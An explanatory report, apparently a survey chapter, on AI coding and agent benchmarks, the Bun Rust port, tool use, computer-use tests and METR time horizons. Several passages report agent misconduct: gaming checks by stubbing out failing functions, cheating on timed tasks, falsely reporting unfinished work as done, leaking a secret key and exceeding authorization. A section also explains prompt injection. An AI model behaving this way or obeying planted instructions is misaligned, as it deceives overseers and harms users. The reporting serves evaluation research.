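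Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

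Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were of patches that passed every test but broke another part of the program or didn't fix the issue at all. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was very unlikely to find these cases, because it examined only problems that o3 often failed.

METR does not claim that models cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises, and clearer instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The reviewers couldn't run the tests, which may have made them more cautious, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had led the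 benchmark at their release.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that grades patches by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must pass for a maintainer to accept it. The rest concern quality and have different weights. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the total weight carried by the criteria it passes.

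FrontierCode grades aspects of a patch that SWE-bench doesn't. If the model writes its own tests, for example, the grader runs them on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the fix isn't testing it. Another check limits which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names in the patch so that a solution isn't rejected over the name of a function. Part of the score also depends on language models' ratings of readability and design.

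One FrontierCode task required a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each long warning would be saved. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have accepted it with a comment, so code that works can get a low score.

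### The latest results

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, added security repairs and performance improvements. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in the previous version, on average. Cognition ran the models itself:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
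| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

The six models' scores spanned eight percentage points on the old version and span 22 on the new one, so larger changes evidently affect some models much more than others. The new version hardly favours its maker, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, because Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came last of the six. But no outside group has confirmed the scores, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also takes its figures from Cognition. OpenAI ran its own newer models on version 2.0 in November. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task.

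Terminal-Bench tests how well agents program, set up systems and repair them using typed commands. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* covers 74 tasks in seven fields, and the organisers accepted each task only if it met 35 quality criteria. Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard with 42.7%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 34.6% and Claude Fable 5 with 34.1%, although each model ran in a different harness. Newer models and a newer version of the test have since appeared, and by October Cognition was comparing FrontierCode with Terminal-Bench 4.0.

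Maintenance also requires people to understand code they aren't changing. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 questions about how large programs behave, such as when a mail server will retry a message it can't deliver and what it will record. To answer, an agent has to run the software and trace what happens across several files. In the first published results, the top models fully answered about 30% of the questions.

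### Whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests whether agents can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The new version's output must match the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt 56% of the programs, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to reproduce gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The researchers estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

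No model finished any of the largest programs, even in an attempt that ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Unsuccessful versions typically passed at least 90% of the tests, but the remaining failures could still make them useless as replacements. All the original programs are open source, and Epoch AI could not rule out that models reproduced some of the code from their training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes another set of large projects, released in September 2026, in which agents have up to 20 hours per project. In one, the agent must rewrite Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code.

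### Porting Bun

The best documented project of this size outside a benchmark is the translation of Bun into the programming language Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is well informed but not impartial.

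Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes before the software runs. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and he estimated that rewriting it in Rust would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could do little else.

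The job suited agents unusually well. The old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun's tests, which make more than a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could check the Rust version unchanged. The compiler lists each error with its location, which gave the agents thousands of small, well-defined tasks. The agents could also translate the 1,448 Zig files largely in parallel. Few software projects specify the correct result so completely. In the FrontierCode tasks, by contrast, the model has to infer part of what the maintainer wants.

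Sumner made the main design decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the structure of the old code, even where a Rust programmer would normally write it differently. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide for the agents. A second document recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Sumner read both, then tried the process on three files before translating the rest.

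Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. For each task, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, so its assumptions were less likely to influence them. A fourth agent applied their corrections. In one case, the reviewers found that code that had compiled and looked plausible would release memory that another component was still using.

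The process went wrong several times. Within minutes of the start, agents working in the same folder were hiding and deleting one another's changes. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He usually changed the instructions to prevent each mistake from recurring, rather than correcting the code by hand. For example, he told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

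According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days, and none of it worked yet. The agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged just over a million lines of new code on 14 May. The computation before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, excluding Sumner's time.

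The complete test suite still missed some faults. By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, features that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, one kind of check always runs the instruction inside it. The Rust equivalent is left out of the version users receive, and in one place this removed a necessary step. The feature still worked in the version developers use for debugging, so the fault was easy to miss.

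Bun 1.4.0 fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. In one test, 2,000 consecutive builds of a small project used 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745. The new version was also 2–5% faster in Sumner's measurements. Some of the improvement came from later work by the team. For example, the program shrank by 18 megabytes on Linux, but the translation from Zig to Rust accounted for only about 7 of those. Around 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory. Sumner expects to reduce this share gradually.

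Anthropic has used the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy on his computer. There is less outside evidence about the quality of the code. Sumner quotes an engineer at the software company Prisma, who found that the new version fixed memory leaks and connection failures in its service, but Anthropic's own tools carried out the 11 rounds of security review that followed the merge. On 19 July, Willison noted that version 1.4.0 was still available only through Bun's test-release channel.

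## Using tools and operating computers

A coding agent edits files and runs tests by calling tools, which are programs that its harness makes available. Models also call tools to search the web, change a customer's booking or operate a desktop computer. By late 2026 the best models answered more than 90% of a set of hard web-research questions, and the top-ranked model completed 44% of a set of long desktop assignments. But agents are still inconsistent and may fail at a task they completed an hour earlier.

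### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out any action. Suppose a shop connects a model to its order database and a customer asks when order 4817 will arrive:

1. The harness has already put a description of each tool into the model's input. One entry gives the name `find_order`, explains that the tool returns the status of an order, and lists the information it needs, an order number.
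2. The model writes a structured request instead of an answer: `{"tool": "find_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4817"}}`.
3. The harness recognises the request, checks its form and queries the database.
4. The harness adds the result to the model's input as text: `{"status": "shipped", "expected": "12 December"}`.
5. The model continues from this longer input and writes that the order has shipped and should arrive on 12 December.

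The model could also have made more calls before answering. Every request goes through the harness, which can block it or require a person's approval. Developers can guarantee a valid format by blocking any token that would break it, but the content can still be wrong, since a request for the wrong order, such as 4871, would also be in a valid format.

Researchers first obtained this behaviour with prompts. *ReAct* (2022), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google, gave a model a few worked examples in which short passages of reasoning alternated with actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and their results. The model then followed the same pattern on new problems. *Toolformer* (2023), by Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta, used training instead. The model inserted calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept only the calls whose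 results made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model on the text with those calls included.

OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface in June 2023, which let developers describe tools in a standard format and receive structured requests from the model to use them. Developers still had to write separate code to connect each application to each service. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. The owner of a service writes one MCP server, which lists the service's tools and runs them, and any application that supports the protocol can use it. Connecting 10 applications to 20 services could require 200 connectors without MCP, but only 30 pieces of software with it, one per application or service. MCP doesn't help a model choose the right tool. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) noted that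 tests of computer-using agents had largely overlooked MCP tools, and built *OSWorld-MCP*, a benchmark that offers agents these tools alongside the mouse and keyboard.

### Searching the web

For web research, the harness provides one tool that searches and another that opens pages. The model reads the results, changes its query and continues until it has an answer. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests this with 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question might ask for a conference paper whose first author studied at one university and whose fourth author studied at another. Confirming a suggested paper takes a few searches, but finding it could mean looking up who wrote each of thousands of papers. At launch, GPT-4o with browsing answered about 2% of the questions, and OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for web research,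 answered about half.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. It mainly tests persistence, since each question has a single short answer. Researching a disputed subject also requires deciding which sources to trust.

### Operating a computer

Many programs offer no tools that a model can call, but an agent can still operate them through the screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model chooses an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing a word. The harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a step limit. Leading models can now find the right button in most screenshots, but a long task may need hundreds of correct actions.

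OSWorld, released in 2024, has 369 short tasks in ordinary desktop programs. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with particular files and windows open. The agent gets a plain-language instruction and works with the mouse and keyboard. A script then inspects the machine, so the agent gets no credit for just reporting success. On the original *OSWorld*, people completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at launch completed 12%.

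The developers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 83.4% in June 2026 (The Decoder, *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*), and the best agent in August scored 90.2% (Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*). The comparison with humans is rough because the human figure comes from the uncorrected tasks, but agents have probably overtaken the people in that study on short tasks. The median task took a person about two minutes.

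*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must read the company's guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover an employee's details from an old report. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working, and if the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user before submitting. Two people completed every task to confirm that it was possible.

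A script checks an average of 27 points in each finished task. Full completion requires every one of them to be correct, while partial credit is the average share of the weighted points an agent earns. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a page by a partner in the project, listed these results among others:

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
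| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (best at the June launch) | 20.6% | 54.8% |

The same page has a second entry for Claude Opus 5, also at maximum effort, with 31.4% and 68.3%. It doesn't explain the difference, so the 44.3% should be treated with some caution.

OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this score includes partial credit and covers only a subset of tasks that need no internet access. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% on the same subset. Comparing Astra's 72.6% with the 20.6% from June would therefore greatly exaggerate the progress. The comparable scores in the table still rose substantially, from 20.6% to 44.3% in about five months.

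Claude Opus 5 earned about 60% of the credit, on average, on the tasks it did not complete. Partial work may be useful to someone who plans to check and finish it, but an expense claim with one wrong account code can still be returned. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Claude Opus 4.8's launch result cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task.

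Longer tasks were harder. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But some tasks were hard for other reasons. In one booking task, an advertisement moved across the screen, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents were also well behind people on long tasks in a newer benchmark that adds phones and other operating systems.

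### Succeeding every time

Customer service agents must follow the same rules correctly in every conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this in simulations of a retailer and an airline. A language model plays the customer from a script that gives it an identity and a goal, such as rescheduling a flight. The agent has tools for reading and changing records, and written rules about what it may do. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent fails if it issues the wrong refund, even if it was polite. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to act, as in a call to technical support.

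Yao and colleagues introduced the measure pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time. By contrast, the original agent would score almost 100% on pass@8, which requires only one success in eight attempts.

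Attempts at a whole benchmark don't follow this formula, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%, though its average on single attempts is also 90%. A company could learn which requests it fails and send those to staff. If the failures are random, the company can't predict which customer will get the wrong refund. Researchers therefore repeat each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate

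pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over tasks. Eight successes in ten attempts, for example, give a pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%.

In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and it succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. More recent models do better on a different test, AA-AnalystAgent, which uses real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average on single attempts must then be between 62.5%, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and 91%, if every question is equally hard for it. Even at 91%, a user who doesn't check the answer takes a substantial risk.

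Coding agents' results also vary between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran the same models in the same harnesses twice on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A median of 13% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

### Common failures

Agents sometimes fail because they send malformed requests to their tools. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi K3 often asked to edit a file without including the new text. OpenHands, an open-source harness, stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, and it stopped 48 of Kimi's runs for this error. In one of those runs, Kimi had worked out a design that passed in two other harnesses, but OpenHands stopped the run after four identical requests, before Kimi had written any code.

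Agents also lose track of what they have learned. In an OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders, new chat messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers while the agents were working, but they kept using outdated rules. Long sessions make this worse because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When the text gets too long, many harnesses replace the earlier part with a summary, which may omit a requirement or the reason a previous attempt failed. An experimental feature in OpenAI's coding harness now lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier text.

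Agents may then report that unfinished work is complete. In Li and colleagues' tests, many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent wrote its own check and treated a pass as proof that the task was done. A person who relies on the agent's summary may never find the error. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that quotes Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

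An agent can do damage even when it completes its task. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a project that contained a secret access key, and another used up the computer's remaining disk space with audio files. OpenAI designed a test of computer use with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, on which Astra failed 2.4% of the time, Claude Opus 5 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.0%. An outside evaluation would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI also developed Astra.

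### Instructions planted in retrieved text

A model receives web pages and emails in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. An attacker can therefore put an instruction on a page, such as to send a private file to a stranger, and an agent that opens the page may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the model still has to infer from context which ones the user has authorized.

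Measured attack success rates are now low. Digital Applied reports that adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the text after each failure, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tests and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

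A low rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.41% chance of success, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. In practice, some situations are probably much easier to exploit than others. Developers therefore also limit what a deceived agent can do. Google offers business customers of Gemini 3.5 Flash a setting that asks the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, and another that stops the task when it detects planted instructions.

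### How much of the progress belongs to the harness

Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters, verification and harnesses, rather than from scaling up the models. Harnesses do matter a lot, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Researchers can test his argument by changing the model and the harness one at a time.

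Newer models have improved a great deal even when the harness stays the same. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores for models using mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness whose only tool is a command line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.5, released the same year, solved 76.8%. Both models had the same tool, so a better harness can't explain the 24-point gain.

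With the model fixed, the effect of the harness varies enormously between studies. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of coding tasks in the coding harness SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose one. Li and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

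| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

Claude scored higher than Astra in OpenHands and 30 points lower in PI. But no harness brought DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3 close to the leading models' best scores. The companies' own harnesses weren't reliably the best. Claude scored 49.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Astra scored 55.6% in OpenAI's Codex.

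Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because each task is worth 1.6 points and each percentage comes from a single scored run. Liu and Han measured this variation by rerunning identical set-ups. They tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. No harness was best overall. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's scores ranged from 93.1% to 95.1% across the three harnesses.

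The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Han also found a few large gaps, including one of 8 to 9 points for a Qwen model in OpenCode, which didn't continue answers that reached the length limit. Li and colleagues traced some failures in PI to commands that never finished, because PI sets no time limit unless the model asks for one, as Astra usually did. A harness can therefore lower a model's score by many points if it handles that model's errors badly, but once it avoids such problems, further engineering seems to add much less, at least in coding. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain for a fixed model, although its token use nearly doubled.

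How well a model follows rules may depend more on how the harness presents information. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of the cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. The harnesses' average scores across all four models differed by less than five percentage points.

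Training makes it difficult to measure exactly how much the model and the harness each contribute. Developers often train a model inside a particular harness, and *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) shows that the model then acquires preferences suited to that harness. A model can therefore score worse at first in a better harness because it hasn't trained in it. In Mu's experiments on simple web tasks, some harnesses offered better options but initially lowered agents' scores. After further training in those harnesses, the agents exceeded their original performance.

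The claim that harnesses account for most of the recent gains has been tested best in coding, where the evidence contradicts it. The other half of Marcus's argument concerns model size, and the evidence doesn't show that larger models account for the gains. Newer models also had more reinforcement learning, and the automatic checks used in that training are symbolic tools in his sense. The effects of these checks end up in the model's parameters, so they count as model gains in a comparison that holds the harness fixed.

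## Completing long tasks without help

Once the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark, developers move to a harder one, and nobody can compare the old and new scores directly. In March 2025 METR introduced a measure that avoids this problem because it is based on how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon of the best models rose from about four minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. However, the values for individual models are very uncertain and come almost entirely from tasks whose results a program can check.

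### How METR calculates a time horizon

No single benchmark had tasks easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. At the other end, RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST fills much of the gap with self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest tasks, which is to write a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and METR recorded a human time of 23 hours and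 37 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in the relevant field, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
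2. METR chooses a harness for the model on a small practice set, then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's probability of success for any length of task.
4. It reads off the length at which this probability is 50%, and does the same for 80%.

The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of estimated difficulty:

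p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. METR gets an interval around h by repeating the calculation many times on random selections of the tasks and runs.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task also has to be a coherent unit of work, so METR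 would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### What the curve predicts

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values determine the slope, β. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 3.42 doublings longer than the 80% horizon, so β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by about a third. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the formula gives a 43% chance of success.

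The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with a half-life of h:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Under this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, far above the 27 that METR found. The two models also disagree about long tasks:

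| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

GPT-5's results suggest why METR's curve is flatter. GPT-5 could reliably do some tasks near its horizon and couldn't do others at all, whereas it would have had mixed results on most of them if every minute of human time carried the same risk of failure. When a set mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length, the average success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, because the agent fails some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones. A constant failure rate may still describe a single long procedure in which every move is equally difficult, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The ratio for one model is weak evidence, since METR's interval for Claude Opus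 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or changed were generally confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then tested 14 models again, including these five:

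| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, so progress looked faster even though the models were the same. METR calculated how long the best horizon took to double, starting from three different years:

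| Models included | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old values for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from METR's scale, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated how difficulty varies with human time from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but METR's assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one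 whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes in METR's tests, so the trend since 2024 starts within the range that is easy to cross. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are both beyond that range. The two models came out nine months apart, and the horizon doubled about 2.4 times between them, or once every 3.7 months. That is slower than doubling every 89 days but much faster than doubling every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025. Two uncertain values can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the acceleration is partly real.

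### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the test suite contains tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours on 3 March after correcting a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier, but with such a wide interval the jump could be due to chance.

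In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The upper end of the scale was already weak because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

### When a model cheats

An agent can also pass a task by cheating. An agent asked to make a program faster, for example, might alter the clock that measures the program's speed. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding how to score them.

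eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that in METR's June evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, if it counted as success. The second value is far outside the range that METR considers reliable.

The flatter a model's success curve, the more a difference in scoring changes its time horizon. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's under both rules, its success rate on an 11.3-hour task would rise from 50% under the strict rule to 86% under the lenient one, enough to multiply the horizon by 24. The suite has few long tasks, so a small number of disputed runs can change the horizon a great deal.

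Sol's true ability may differ from both values. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. But an employer would have to redo the work on which Sol cheated, so the lower value is a better guide to what the model would deliver. In some 2026 tests, agents also went beyond what their operators had authorized.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks than TH1.1, and some that are more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology publication The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks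 that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. The earlier results give a similar rate. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 3.5 times in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or roughly once every 3.7 months. The comparison uses two different suites, so the close match may be partly luck, but it shows no sign that progress on these tasks slowed in 2026.

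The figure of a week is less certain. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people have attempted the tasks under test conditions. Asking someone to spend a week on a task costs thousands of dollars, and a reliable average needs several people. The longer tasks solve the problem of having too few tasks that models fail, but they make METR more dependent on estimates of how long people take.

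### How much depends on the human times

The human times had drawn criticism long before the update. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's description of the sample partly supports him, since most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they work faster than typical professionals, METR underestimates both how long the tasks take and the models' horizons.

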